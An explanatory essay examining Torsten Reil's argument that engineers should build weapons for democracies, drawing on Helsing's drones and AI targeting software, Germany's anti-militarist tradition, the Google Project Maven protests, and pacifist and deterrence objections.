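# Torsten Reil on the ethics of technologists working in defence

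## Reil, Helsing and the German debate about arms

Torsten Reil, a German technology entrepreneur, is the co-founder and co-chief executive of Helsing, a Munich defence company that makes military software, drones and other weapons. He argues that building weapons for democracies is morally justified and that good engineers should be willing to do it. That position is contentious in Germany, where for decades many scientists and engineers regarded arms work as something a decent person avoided. Opinion moved sharply only after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, eleven months after Reil and his two partners founded the company.

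### Reil's career before Helsing

Reil studied biology and worked in video games before moving into defence. He took a first degree in biology at Oxford and a master's in evolutionary and adaptive systems at Sussex, according to the Academy of Interactive Arts & Sciences' *Torsten Reil*, and then began doctoral research in Oxford's zoology department. There he built computer simulations of nervous systems and used genetic algorithms to make simulated bodies walk without specifying the movements himself. These algorithms generate many candidate control programs, keep those that produce the best movement, vary them and repeat until usable movement appears.

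Animators could use movement of this kind, and in 2001 Reil co-founded NaturalMotion to sell the technique. The University of Oxford's *Oxford digital spin-out completes $500m sale* describes what followed. The makers of films such as *Troy* took an interest in the first product, and games companies bought a later one to animate characters on consoles. NaturalMotion then produced its own mobile games, including *CSR Racing*. It had about 260 employees by 2014, when the American games company Zynga bought it for more than $527 million. Reil stayed on for a time as chief executive and left fifteen years after founding the company. PocketGamer.biz's *NaturalMotion co-founder and CEO Torsten Reil leaves after 15 years* reports that he left on amicable terms for a "personal break".

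### Helsing: from software to weapons

Reil founded Helsing in March 2021 with Gundbert Scherf, who had worked in the German Ministry of Defence, and Niklas Köhler, a machine-learning engineer whose company became part of Helsing. Reil and Scherf are co-chief executives, and Köhler is president and chief product officer. Reil has said that Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 was part of his motive. An early investment by Daniel Ek, the founder of Spotify, made Helsing known well outside the defence world and led to protests by musicians.

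Helsing initially sold only software. Armies already owned radars, cameras and other sensors that produced more data than their staff could read, and Helsing's programs turned that data into a picture of the battlefield. The company worked through established manufacturers, signing partnerships with Rheinmetall in 2022 (since ended) and with the Swedish aircraft maker Saab in 2023. Its software products include Altra, Cirra and Centaur. Altra combines reconnaissance from drones and other sources and passes target information to artillery or drones. Cirra analyses threats in electronic warfare, the contest over radar and radio signals. Centaur flies combat aircraft, and in 2025 it piloted a Saab Gripen E in trials against a Gripen with a human pilot.

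Helsing then began to make its own weapons. Its *Fact sheet* (2025) dates the company's work in Ukraine to November 2022 and includes the deployment of strike drones in that work. A strike drone, or loitering munition, is an uncrewed aircraft that carries a warhead and destroys itself on its target. Helsing has two models, the HF-1 and the HX-2. Ukrainian manufacturers build the HF-1, which is cheap and has a plywood fuselage. Helsing announced the HX-2 in December 2024 and builds it itself at a factory in southern Germany. The HX-2 has a range of about 100 kilometres and carries up to 5 kilograms of explosive, and its software lets it navigate without satellite positioning, which Russian forces routinely jam. By early 2025 Ukraine was receiving 4,000 HF-1s at German expense, and Helsing had agreed to supply 6,000 HX-2s. In April 2025 Bloomberg News reported that former employees, investors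 and military experts had complained about high prices and unreliable software.

Two larger machines followed in 2025. The SG-1 Fathom is an underwater glider that can listen for ships and submarines for up to 90 days without surfacing. The CA-1 Europa is an uncrewed combat aircraft, 11 metres long and with a maximum take-off weight of four tonnes, which Helsing says is engineered for "fully autonomous operations". Its first flight is due in 2027. Helsing bought an aircraft maker, Grob, and an underwater-vehicle company, Blue Ocean, to build such machines. It opened a factory for the glider in Plymouth in November 2025, according to Helsing's *Latest News*, but closed it after losing a Royal Navy contract to a competitor.

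### Helsing in late 2026

Investors valued the company at about €5 billion in its July 2024 funding round, €12 billion in June 2025 and $18 billion in July 2026. Helsing (2026) announced that it had raised $1.8 billion in the latest of these rounds from investors including JPMorganChase, a Goldman Sachs fund and Canada's public pension investor. The company says it is still predominantly European-owned. Ek co-chairs the board with Tom Enders, a former head of Airbus.

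The German government became a customer for Helsing's strike drones in 2026, though on a smaller scale than the headlines suggested. On 25 February the budget committee of Germany's parliament, the Bundestag, approved first contracts with Helsing and a Berlin competitor, Stark Defence. AFP's *German MPs approve military drones deal with start-ups Stark, Helsing* (2026) put their combined value at €536 million. According to Militarnyi's *Bundestag Cuts Funding for Kamikaze Drones for German Army*, Helsing's share was €267.7 million and Stark's €268.6 million, and the committee cut the ceiling for the whole purchase, including these first contracts, from about €4.4 billion to €2 billion, or €1 billion for each company. Großwald's *Bundestag Approves Helsing HX-2 and Stark Defence Virtus Loitering Munition Procurement* gives the quantity as 4,300 HX-2s, or roughly €62,000 each if Helsing's whole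 contract goes on drones. They are meant first for the brigade that Germany is stationing in Lithuania to deter a Russian attack.

The armed forces have not yet placed firm orders for most of those drones. The Bundestag allowed them to buy the HX-2 in series only once it had passed qualification. In mid-November, the drone completed one phase of that process, flying with live warheads against hard targets at the Meppen test centre. Großwald's *Bundeswehr Completes HX-2 Live-Warhead Trials, but Series Orders Wait on Qualification* (2026) reports that firm orders cover only the munitions for the tests until the remaining phases are complete.

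Meanwhile, Helsing keeps widening its range of products. In September, at a demonstration for Germany's digital minister, the CA-1 Europa shot down human pilots in a simulator (Rhein-Zeitung, *Helsing-Drohnenjet schlägt im Simulator echte Piloten*, 2026). In October, Helsing entered air defence with an autonomous system called CONTRA and two interceptor missiles for use against cruise missiles and fast jet-powered drones (hartpunkt, *CONTRA, AD-1 Inferno und AD-2 Ambush*, 2026).

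On 11 November Helsing presented Clarity, a platform of AI agents that recognises targets and assigns weapons to them, according to hartpunkt's *Helsing stellt neue Targeting-Software Clarity vor* (2026). Helsing says Clarity keeps a human in the loop. An operator checks the evidence for each target, decides whether to engage it and must give approval before a target is passed to a weapon. EconoTimes' *Helsing Launches Battlefield AI Platform With Human Review of Targets* (2026) reports that the company named no military customer and no date for entry into service.

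### Why arms work was disreputable in Germany

The oldest reason is that Germans who went into weapons after 1945 joined an industry whose engineers and industrialists had used slave labour under the Nazis. Concentration-camp prisoners assembled the V-2 rocket in tunnels at Mittelbau-Dora, where about a third of some 60,000 prisoners died. After the war, American tribunals at Nuremberg convicted Friedrich Flick, Alfried Krupp and managers of the chemical company IG Farben of crimes that included the use of slave labour.

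The constitution of 1949 reflects the same history. It forbids preparations for a war of aggression, protects those who refuse armed service on grounds of conscience, and lets companies make or sell weapons of war only with the federal government's permission. West Germany had no army until 1955. When the government then considered giving it nuclear weapons, eighteen leading physicists and chemists, including Otto Hahn and Werner Heisenberg, declared in April 1957 that none of them would take part in making, testing or using such weapons. Their declaration became the best-known German example of scientists refusing military work. It was narrower than people sometimes remember, because the eighteen conceded that mutual fear of the hydrogen bomb was helping to keep the peace and doubted only that it would continue to.

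A mass movement grew up alongside the scientists. Peace groups held Easter marches every year from 1960, and in the early 1980s hundreds of thousands of people demonstrated against stationing new American nuclear missiles in West Germany. The Greens, a party with roots in that movement, entered parliament in 1983.

Universities turned the sentiment into rules. In 1986 the University of Bremen adopted a civil clause (*Zivilklausel*), a commitment to do research only for civilian purposes, and about seventy universities and colleges came to have one in some form. The clauses are hard to enforce because much research in computing or materials has both civilian and military uses, and because the constitution protects freedom of research. They also don't bind graduates. Their influence on young engineers was more indirect, through training at a university that had declared it did not do military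 research.

Even so, Germany was for years among the world's largest arms exporters, and companies such as Rheinmetall and Heckler & Koch sold to armies on several continents. The industry was legal, but many talented graduates would not have considered working in it.

### The turn of 2022

On 27 February 2022, three days after the invasion of Ukraine began, Chancellor Olaf Scholz told the Bundestag that Europe had reached a *Zeitenwende*, a turning point in history. He announced a special fund of €100 billion to re-equip the armed forces and promised to spend more than two per cent of national income on defence each year. The German constitution limits public borrowing, so parliament had to amend it to create the fund. The government and the conservative opposition together provided the necessary two-thirds majority that June. The day before his speech, Scholz had agreed to send Ukraine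 anti-tank weapons and anti-aircraft missiles, despite Germany's long-standing reluctance to arm countries at war. In 2025 parliament exempted most defence spending from the borrowing limit.

Armed drones show how far the argument moved. In December 2020 the Social Democrats, then the junior party in government, refused to let the armed forces put missiles on drones they had already leased, saying the country had not debated the matter enough. In April 2022, with a Social Democrat as chancellor, the Bundestag's committees approved the missiles. AFP judged that by the time of the strike-drone contracts, the Russian threat and the use of drones in Ukraine had "largely pushed aside such concerns". The Greens and the Left still criticised the contracts, but according to Connor and Shelton (2026), in *Germany news*, this was mainly because Peter Thiel, the American billionaire and funder of far-right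 candidates, was an investor in Stark. That objection concerns who profits from one weapon-maker and does not address whether Germany should have the weapon.

In 2024 Bavaria, Helsing's home state, passed a law that forbids its public universities from having civil clauses, which limit research to civilian purposes.

Germans still disagree about arms. In early 2023 hundreds of thousands of people signed a petition by the feminist publisher Alice Schwarzer and the left-wing politician Sahra Wagenknecht against further arms deliveries to Ukraine. On the day of the drone vote, as Connor and Shelton recount, the Left and the far-right Alternative for Germany accused the government of putting too much emphasis on military means in a resolution on Ukraine. Forty years after the missile protests, the Greens complained that the same resolution did not go far enough.

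### Pacifism, anti-militarism and just war theory

People who object to weapons work do so on quite different grounds, and an answer to one of them may leave another untouched.

Absolute pacifism is the view that war is always wrong. An absolute pacifist would refuse to take up arms even against soldiers invading her own town.

Contingent pacifism holds that a just war is possible in principle but that real wars are almost never just. A contingent pacifist might accept that a country may defend itself and still oppose a particular defensive war because its bombing will predictably kill many civilians. This view is harder to dismiss with an example of an evil aggressor, since a contingent pacifist can agree that the aggressor is evil and still deny that the war, as actually fought, will be just.

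Anti-militarism is opposition to arms industries, rearmament and military influence on society. It does not require rejecting all self-defence. A trade unionist who would help defend her country against invasion, but campaigns against converting a car factory to tank production, is an anti-militarist, not a pacifist.

Just war theory, the main rival to pacifism, has roots in Christian theology and is now common in secular ethics and law. Its proponents judge separately whether a war may be fought at all (*jus ad bellum*) and how it may be fought (*jus in bello*). Ukraine's decision to resist invasion in 2022 was justified on almost any version of the theory, because it was defence against an armed attack. But a Ukrainian unit that deliberately fired on a Russian apartment block would do wrong even though its country's cause was just. Engineers have trouble applying either test to their own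 work, because they usually finish a weapon before anyone knows which war it will be used in or who will give the orders.

### Where Reil has made his case

Reil has made his arguments mostly in interviews and talks. The main sources are a 2023 interview in WIRED, a long appearance in December 2024 on 20VC (a podcast by the venture capitalist Harry Stebbings), a 2025 interview in the Financial Times, and several conference appearances that year. In a printed interview, a journalist chooses which of his remarks to include. A podcast lets Reil develop a point at length, but the host and audience are more interested in start-ups than in moral philosophy. On stage he has a few minutes and often a sympathetic audience. Spoken arguments also tend to skip steps that a critic would want to see, so readers have to piece together some of his premises from remarks made years apart.

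In its statement on ethics, Helsing calls the protection of open, democratic societies "our civic duty and collective responsibility", and describes regular ethics workshops for staff and guidelines for choosing which democracies it works with. The language is close to that of Reil, who usually speaks of defending an open society, by which he means a country whose people may say what they want and be who they want to be. The statement is good evidence of Helsing's declared policy, including its rule of selling only to democracies. But it is undated and unsigned, and its "we" covers the whole company, so it cannot establish what Reil himself believes, any more than an interview with Scherf or Köhler can.

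## Why Reil says engineers should work on defence

Pieced together from remarks he made between 2023 and 2025, Reil's argument has five premises.

1. Open societies are worth protecting, and their citizens cannot take them for granted. In the 2023 WIRED interview, which Contrary Research quotes, Reil said that people who want to "be who we want to be and say what we want to say" must be able to protect the societies that let them.

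2. The threat is real. In the same interview he traced his concern to Russia's annexation of Crimea in 2014 and the "lack of reaction by European and Western governments in general". He returned to Crimea on 20VC in December 2024. According to Recall's *Torsten Reil, Helsing Founder* (2024), a machine-written summary of that interview, he argued that a state with territorial ambitions had learned it could act without serious consequences. When he and his partners founded Helsing, they expected Russia to invade Ukraine and China to invade Taiwan. The invasion of Ukraine came sooner than they had thought.

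3. Defence now depends on software and AI. On 20VC Reil warned of a "Tesla moment", in which newcomers with better software and autonomy overtake the established arms industry, as happened to carmakers. At Helsing's first press day, in July 2025, he added that Europe could not put the work off. Resilience Media's *The Long Read* (2025) quotes him as saying that anyone who waits five to seven years to build military AI "simply cannot catch up anymore".

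4. The work needs the best engineers. Reil asked in 2023: "if the best Google engineers are not prepared to work on this, who is?" He explained on 20VC why quality matters more to him than numbers. Three or four exceptional people can achieve a great deal in software, and he would rather employ one outstanding engineer than two good ones.

5. Whoever builds the technology sets its ethical limits, so Europe should build its own. At the Resilience Conference in October 2025 Reil called for "homegrown systems that we control", including "the ethics side of it", and gave as his example how much autonomy to accept in a weapon. Resilience Media's *Helsing CEO Torsten Reil Urges Europe to Build for Defence Tech Sovereignty* (2025) reports the speech. The company makes the same argument on its ethics page, where Helsing states that open societies "cannot leave the development of advanced defence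 technologies to third parties".

Few people except absolute pacifists would dispute that open societies deserve protection, and the invasion of Ukraine in 2022 confirmed the warning about Russia. But Crimea supports less of Reil's argument than he suggests. Western governments had plenty of weapons in 2014 and chose not to respond forcefully, and better software would not have changed their minds. Reil partly concedes this. He said on 20VC that democratic societies had not wanted to think about defence again, and he called it intellectually lazy to stop there. The war in Ukraine is better evidence for the premise about software. Reil told Stebbings that there are jamming stations every few kilometres along the front, which is why the HX-2's ability to navigate without satellites matters.

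### Project Maven

Reil's question about Google's engineers refers to a protest in 2018. The Pentagon had more drone footage than its analysts could watch, and in September 2017 Google signed a contract to supply AI for Project Maven, a programme to detect and track vehicles and other objects in the video. In April 2018 employees published an open letter to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, objecting to the work. Early reports gave about 3,000 signatures, and the total later passed 4,000, according to Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Over 4000 Google employees oppose development of machine-learning software* (2018).

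The letter, which Global News' *Google employees ask tech giant to pull out of Pentagon AI project* prints in full, begins with the signatories' belief that "Google should not be in the business of war". They asked Pichai to cancel the project and promise that neither Google nor its contractors would ever build warfare technology. Diane Greene, head of Google's cloud business, had assured staff that the software would not fly drones or launch weapons, but the signatories answered that the military could easily use it for these tasks once Google had delivered it. They also feared for Google's reputation and its ability to recruit. They wrote that Microsoft and Amazon's participation did not excuse Google's, because Google's history and its reach into billions of lives set it apart.

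More than a dozen employees resigned. Peter Asaro, an academic who backed the protest, asked whether a global company with access to so many people's lives should "bolster one country's military dominance".

On 1 June Greene told staff that Google would let the contract lapse in March 2019 (Fortune's *Google Won't Continue Its A.I. Drone Deal With Pentagon After Staff Protests*, 2018). The following week Pichai published AI principles that ruled out AI for weapons, but he said Google would keep working with the military in other areas, such as cybersecurity (SecurityWeek's *Google Won't Use Artificial Intelligence for Weapons*).

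Reil told WIRED that he "just didn't understand the logic of it". He argued that an open society needs protection, that this takes good engineers, and that some of the best were declining to help. But much of the signatories' case was about Google in particular. Google holds the email and search histories of people in nearly every country, which gives it a reason to stay out of one country's wars that a company founded to supply armies doesn't have. Reil's reply doesn't address that reason. It is a better answer to the letter's broadest claim, that helping the American government with military surveillance and "potentially lethal outcomes" was unacceptable in itself.

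The Google staff wrote that "We cannot outsource the moral responsibility of our technologies to third parties," and concluded that Google should not build the technology. Helsing also says that democracies cannot leave it to third parties, but concludes that they should build it. The staff were worried about what a customer would do with their work, whereas Helsing is worried about who will do the work if it doesn't.

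Reil's question has an answer in Maven's case, where Palantir, an American data-analysis company, became the main supplier. In November 2026 Resilience Media described Helsing's new targeting platform, Clarity, as a competitor to "Palantir's Maven".

### Google since 2018

Google dropped its pledge in February 2025. Until then, its principles had listed four kinds of application the company would not pursue, including weapons and certain surveillance technologies, according to Jewish World Review. Demis Hassabis, head of the company's AI laboratory Google DeepMind, and his colleague James Manyika gave a reason similar to Reil's: "We believe democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune (2025)).

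Many of the staff disagreed, and in April 2026 about 600 signed a letter asking Pichai to keep Google's AI out of classified military work. SiliconANGLE's *Hundreds of Google employees sign letter* (2026) reports that they wrote "our proximity to this technology creates a responsibility" to prevent its most dangerous uses. Reil also reasons from what engineers can do to what they should do, but he concludes that they should work on defence.

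Google signed anyway, and agreed to let the Pentagon use its Gemini models on classified networks for "any lawful purpose". Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reported that the letter had by then gathered about a thousand signatures, but that employees had much less leverage than in 2018, partly because of layoffs. A former employee who had resigned over Maven told her that Google had also shut down many internal mailing lists and its internal social network, which made organising harder.

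In June a Google director resigned over the contracts, according to Collins's *Google Management Has Lost Its Moral Compass* (2026). In October Sofia Liguori, a DeepMind engineer who had joined to work on routing power through electrical grids, resigned over Google's contracts with the American and Israeli militaries. She told Biddle, in *Google DeepMind Engineer Resigns in Protest of Pentagon Contract* (2026), that she would not stay at a company that was going to help kill people. On 12 November two unions asked Britain's Central Arbitration Committee, which resolves disputes between employers and unions, to confirm that they had enough support for a recognition ballot at DeepMind. The ballot would cover about 1,000 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026). The company said it had acted in good faith throughout.

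Some opponents would have accepted military work on stricter terms. Alex Turner, a research scientist at DeepMind, wrote a 25-page proposal for contract language and oversight that would have kept limits on autonomous weapons and mass surveillance. Turner (2026) recounts in *Why I left Google DeepMind* that Google signed without those limits and he left. Reil asks who will do the work if the best engineers refuse, but his question leaves out people like Turner, who were willing to do it under conditions their employer would not insist on.

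The contract also casts doubt on Reil's claim that whoever builds the technology sets its ethical limits. Google built Gemini, yet Turner says the company cannot veto what the Pentagon does with it and has promised to adjust its safety filters on request. Anthropic, a rival AI company, refused such terms, and the Pentagon ordered the armed forces and their contractors to stop using its products. A builder may therefore give up control by signing a contract, and if it refuses, the customer can go elsewhere. Reil's claim is more plausible if "we" means European states. A government that buys from a company subject to its own laws can decide how much autonomy it wants without depending on what an American supplier allows. But then ministers set the ethical limits, and an engineer who joins Helsing to influence those limits has less say than Reil's argument suggests.

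### Permitted, admirable or required

Three conclusions could follow from Reil's premises. The weakest is that defence work is permitted. A stronger one is that it is admirable, meaning that an engineer who takes it does something good but could have declined without blame. The strongest is that it is a duty, and that she does wrong if she declines without a good excuse.

Reil's words support the view that if an open society is worth protecting and someone must build what protects it, the people who do so are at least not doing wrong merely by building it, and may deserve credit. His question about Google's engineers suggests some kind of duty, because it implies that something has gone wrong if all of them refuse, but it does not follow that each of them must accept. He comes closest to the language of obligation on 20VC, where, in Recall's paraphrase, he said that founders owe it to society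 to help make Europe independent in the technologies that matter most. He was talking about founders rather than engineers, and he included energy and semiconductors alongside defence.

Helsing goes further and calls it "our civic duty" to preserve the freedom of open societies, which it says increasingly requires technologies such as AI. Taken literally, the duty is to protect freedom, and building weapons is one way to do that. Citizens can also do their part by serving in the army, paying the taxes that fund it, voting for a larger defence budget or keeping a hospital's computers safe from attack, and some of these need engineers as much as building drones does.

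A duty that falls on a whole society doesn't fall on each member in the same way. A town needs firefighters, but a resident who becomes a teacher has done nothing wrong as long as enough others volunteer. If too few volunteer, the pressure on those who could do the job grows. Whether engineers have a duty to work on defence therefore depends partly on whether defence companies are short of them. Reil had a stronger case in 2021, when, as he told the Resilience Conference, European venture capitalists "didn't want to touch defence". By July 2025 Helsing had doubled its staff to 600 in a year. That growth makes it harder to argue that any particular engineer must join, though it doesn't prove Europe has enough defence engineers.

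If Helsing can fill a post with the next candidate, an engineer's decision to accept or refuse it hardly affects Europe's defences. Reil can reply that exceptional engineers are not interchangeable, which is why he wants the best. Turner reasoned similarly about quitting. He judged that Google would not care if a hundred ordinary research engineers quit, but that it might listen if a few people it could not easily replace were ready to leave. If both are right about talent, the choice matters most for a small number of people, and their arguments about those people give an average engineer little guidance on what she should do.

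The record at Google is mixed on this point. The 2018 protest did not end Maven, but it kept one of the world's strongest AI companies out of weapons work for almost seven years. A similar protest failed in 2026, and the Pentagon had other suppliers anyway. It named eight companies in its agreements on AI for classified networks, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Resignations Put Pentagon AI Oversight Under Scrutiny* (2026).

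### Medical imaging or drone detection

Köhler has compared medical imaging with drone detection. A machine-learning engineer with a job offer from each field could train a model to find small tumours in scans or small drones in camera images. Much of the technique is the same. In either job she would collect labelled examples, train the model to pick out a faint shape against a cluttered background, and decide how many false alarms to tolerate in order to miss fewer real cases.

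On Reil's premises, it is acceptable for her to take the drone job. If her software warns soldiers or a power station of an incoming attack, people could understandably admire her for it. But finding tumours is admirable too, and nothing said so far obliges her to choose the drone job.

She would need to know more about the two jobs to conclude that she has a duty to choose one over the other. If the medical company could replace her within a month with someone nearly as good, while the drone team would go without for a year, she has a strong reason to choose defence. If the shortage is at the medical company, Reil's question about who will do the work if the best engineers won't gives her a reason to work on cancer instead.

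Reil could answer that security comes first, since a hospital under bombardment cannot treat anyone. That is a good argument for having enough defence, but it does not show that the next engineer is always more useful at a drone company than at a hospital.

Drone detection is also among the easiest kinds of defence work to justify. Helsing makes strike drones as well, and an engineer willing to help soldiers detect incoming drones may not want to help build drones that target soldiers. She needs a separate argument for that work, about who will use the drones and against whom.

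### Engineers' own reasons

Reil said on 20VC that Helsing constantly pursues recruits, searching through LinkedIn and personal contacts until it finds the right person. He praised Europe's engineers for their work ethic and their desire to make a difference. He also said the company's attention to ethics was partly a way to attract people with different backgrounds and views. Helsing's chief operating officer, Sam Rogerson, told journalists at the July 2025 press day that the best candidates work at the American technology giants, are expensive, and want to be more than "coders for hire".

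Köhler has described candidates who arrive sceptical about working on weapons. Helsing says that ethics comes up in nearly every candidate interview and that the company is proud of this. This suggests applicants still feel they need to justify the work, even though German attitudes have changed since 2022.

Those who joined Helsing give both moral and professional reasons. In *How we got into defence tech and why we're joining Helsing*, Mattwich and Wong describe founding an AI consultancy that grew to about 20 people and worked for retailers and media companies as well as on defence, which fascinated them most. They wanted democratic nations to lead in military AI, and they liked the challenge of making software that has to be unusually robust and safe. Their account appeared on Helsing's own blog and ends with a link to its job openings.

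A Helsing designer gives a more personal account in an undated essay, *Why I left consumer tech for defense*. The designer had spent years persuading people to spend slightly more time on apps that did not improve their lives, and wanted work that mattered. The designer acknowledges uncomfortable questions about who will use the tools and under what rules, but answers that without people who think about ethics "the systems get built anyway -- just worse". This is a better reply to the problem of replacement than Reil's question, because it concerns how well someone does the work rather than whether anyone does it. But an engineer at a company that arms a dictatorship could say the same, so the reply depends on Reil's first premise, that the society in question is worth defending.

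All these accounts come from people who accepted the job. They show that thoughtful engineers can find reasons to work at Helsing, but not how many others considered it and declined, or why. The Google protesters can't stand in for those who declined, because most of them never applied to a weapons company. They joined a firm known for search and research that later took on military work, whereas people who apply to Helsing know from the start what it makes.

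## Pacifist and anti-militarist objections, and Reil's answers

Many of the protesters at Google objected to the company's work for one customer. Pacifists and anti-militarists go further and doubt that anyone should do the work Reil recommends.

### Killing in war

An absolute pacifist can accept everything Reil says about the value of an open society and still turn down a job at Helsing. She believes it is wrong to kill a Russian conscript who had no say in the invasion, even to defend a free country, and that an engineer who builds the drone that kills him shares responsibility, whoever buys the drone.

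Many pacifists also deny that weapons can bring peace. Margot Käßmann, a former head of the Protestant Church in Germany, and the singer-songwriter Konstantin Wecker argue in *Entrüstet euch!* that non-violence is the only way out of conflict. Helene Stöcker, a German feminist and pacifist, wrote in 1928 that people no longer dared deny that war was a crime, but always thought the enemy was committing it. She held everyone who believed war was unavoidable partly responsible for it. Her criticism applies to Reil, who founded Helsing expecting two invasions, but it offers little guidance to a country that has already been invaded.

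Reil does not seem to have answered absolute pacifists directly in any interview, in German or English. His closest reply is a 2023 remark that free people must be able to protect their societies. This assumes that people may kill to protect a society, which absolute pacifists deny. Others have tried to answer them. In *Pazifismus* (2026), an issue of the German political journal APuZ, the political scientist Herfried Münkler doubts that good moral intentions can bring about peace. He is questioning whether pacifism works, which leaves open whether killing is wrong.

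Reil has more to offer contingent pacifists. In the same issue, the philosopher Olaf Müller defends a similar view, which he calls relative pacifism. He would allow war only after a stubborn search for peaceful alternatives has failed. In a discussion published by the bpb, Germany's federal agency for civic education, a speaker who holds this view says the Allied war against Nazi Germany was right on the whole, but he considers the bombing of German cities a war crime. He adds that some non-violent resistance was possible even under the Nazis.

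A pacifist who allows one exception can ask whether defending Ukraine or Lithuania would be another. Reil's appeal to freedom gives her a reason to say yes, and his account of Crimea gives her a reason to doubt that milder responses would stop Russia. She would still want to know how an army will use the drones and whether governments have really tried everything else, but Reil says much less about those questions.

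### Deterrence and the arms race

Reil's best argument for people who hate war is that the right weapons could prevent one by making an attacker expect to lose more than it would gain. Russia has more soldiers and tanks near NATO's eastern border than the alliance could quickly bring there, so Reil wants Europe to deter an attack with large numbers of cheap strike drones. According to Recall, he spoke of thousands or tens of thousands on 20VC in December 2024. In April 2025, Bloomberg quoted him as saying that 100,000 HX-2 drones would prevent a land invasion of Europe once and for all.

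At Helsing's press day that July, he explained why he thought the danger was urgent. He said Russia makes or refurbishes about 1,500 tanks a year and puts most of them into storage, so "we have to assume that [Putin] intends to use them somehow", and "probably not in Ukraine". According to Resilience Media, Helsing staff said they had been briefed that the German army would use up to 2,000 autonomous systems a day in a full-scale war, or 120,000 in the first 60 days. They put the required stock at nearly 200,000, because Russia might destroy 40 to 50 per cent of the stores in the first hours.

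If such a stockpile prevented an invasion, it would save Russian as well as European lives, and a contingent pacifist should count that in its favour. An absolute pacifist would still object, because a threat deters only if somebody is prepared to carry it out, and she thinks it wrong to be prepared to kill.

The older objection to deterrence is that each side's weapons give the other a reason to build more. This can happen even if neither side wants war, because each can see the other's weapons but has to guess at its intentions. The Second Vatican Council declared in 1965 that the arms race was not a safe way to keep the peace and that it diverted money from relieving poverty. The theologian Severin Renoldner points out that the Council also upheld a right to legitimate defence.

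Christoph Marischka presses this point in *Beispiel „Drohnenwall"* (2025), written for the Informationsstelle Militarisierung (IMI), a German anti-militarist research group. He criticises the "drone wall" that Scherf proposed in March 2025, a belt of tens of thousands of strike drones along NATO's eastern flank. Scherf said it could replace minefields because it would fight enemy forces but let friendly troops through. Marischka thinks readers should reconsider that remark before calling the wall defensive. His doubt is reasonable, because a minefield obstructs both armies, whereas a barrier that opens for one of them could also cover its advance.

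Reil answers worries about an arms race by saying that Europe's adversaries are already in one. On 20VC he pointed to Russia's Lancet strike drone and to the Shahed, an Iranian drone that Russia makes under licence, and said their software was improving. He also argues that adversaries will not keep to the "ethical red lines" of democracies, and may take shortcuts that democracies refuse. He concluded that democracies need to lead in technology if they want to keep their limits without falling behind. A participant in a discussion on military ethics made nearly the same argument in Ethik und Militär's *If you do without superior technologies you forgo the ability to act*.

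This is a good answer to anyone who wants Europe to disarm alone and hopes that Russia will follow. It is weaker against the fear that more European drones will lead to more Russian ones. Reil's phrase "once and for all" is particularly hard to defend. Simon Brünjes, who runs Helsing's drone operations in Ukraine, told the Ukrainian news agency Ukrinform in *Combat AI from Europe* that battlefield conditions change about every two weeks as each side adapts its jamming. A stockpile of 100,000 drones would need constant updating to remain a deterrent, because Russia would keep working on countermeasures.

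Marischka doubts that drones would decide such a war. He argues that numbers and the ability to recruit soldiers are deciding the war in Ukraine, despite the new technology, and that American faith in superior technology led to failure in Iraq and Afghanistan. But in Iraq and Afghanistan the US was trying to control countries it had invaded, while Reil wants to stop an invading army at the border, which is a more limited task.

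### Who profits from the warning

Marischka also objects to who is giving the warning. Scherf proposed the drone wall within days of the vote that freed German defence spending from the borrowing limit. A week later, the sales director of Quantum Systems, another German drone company, told a newspaper that the wall could be in place within a year. In early April, while the parties were still negotiating a new government, the defence ministry said it would sign contracts for attack drones within days. Marischka concludes that industry's interests have replaced strategy, and that the rush serves to enrich companies and escape parliamentary control. IMI (2026) describes similar behaviour by Armin Papperger, the head of Rheinmetall, who joined the debate about how to spend the €100 billion fund as soon as Scholz announced it.

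The order of events does not prove that the companies caused the decision, since the war in Ukraine had given every army reason to want strike drones. Parliament also had some power over the purchase, as its budget committee showed when it later cut the ceiling by more than half.

Elke Schwarz, a political theorist at Queen Mary University of London, is more concerned with how investors finance the new companies. She told a podcast of the Carnegie Council, an American ethics institute, that venture capitalists expect most of their investments to disappoint and perhaps one in ten to grow enough to pay for the rest. A weapons company they finance therefore has to grow fast. It also improves its products by testing them in real wars, so in her view a whole business comes to depend on conflict. She argues that people uphold democracy through political work and argument, and that war tends to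 weaken democratic oversight, so she regards talk of protecting democracy as effective marketing. She allows that some founders may sincerely believe that preventing war sometimes requires weapons.

Much of her description fits Helsing. Reil said on 20VC that simulation cannot replace testing hardware in places such as Ukraine. Helsing's managers say that companies like theirs spend 30 to 40 per cent on research and development, against about 3 per cent at traditional arms companies, and do so before any government orders. Scherf compares this to pharmaceutical companies that started work on Covid vaccines without waiting for state contracts. The comparison is fair on profit, since making money from a vaccine does not imply having caused the disease. But it leaves out the possibility that a rival state may respond to new weapons by building up its own forces.

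Reil has a financial interest in being believed. Germany's first contract implies a price of roughly €62,000 per HX-2, so 100,000 of them would cost more than €6 billion. *Defence AI company Helsing hits $18bn valuation in $1.8bn Series E* (Singsit, 2026) reports that investors wanted to buy considerably more of the company in July than it was offering. None of this makes his warning false. He had already sold one company for half a billion dollars, and he started Helsing when most European investors refused to invest in defence, which is some evidence that he believes what he says. In October 2025 he also said that the sector was in a bubble and that 80 per cent of Europe's defence start-ups probably wouldn't survive, according to Bloomberg's *Helsing Co-CEO Reil Warns of Defense Tech Bubble in Europe* (2025), although such a warning doesn't harm Helsing as the market leader.

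Reil's financial interest is a reason to check his claims with people who don't share it. His claims about the danger from Russia are easy to check, because the Baltic and Nordic governments, which have to pay for the weapons, say much the same. It is harder to check how many drones Europe needs, because the figures come from a company that makes drones.

### The Spotify protests

Musicians raised a different objection, to the source of Helsing's funding. In November 2021 Prima Materia, Spotify founder Daniel Ek's investment company, invested €100 million in Helsing, and Ek joined its board. Some listeners cancelled their Spotify subscriptions and called for a boycott, and Skee Mask, an electronic musician from Munich, removed his music from the service. Helsing sold only software then, and the protest soon faded.

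The objection returned on a larger scale in June 2025, when Prima Materia led a €600 million investment in Helsing, which by then made strike drones. At the end of the month, the American band Deerhoof announced it was leaving Spotify, writing, "We don't want our music killing people." Xiu Xiu and King Gizzard & the Lizard Wizard followed in July. In September, Massive Attack asked its record company to remove its music, arguing that fans' money and musicians' work were funding lethal technology.

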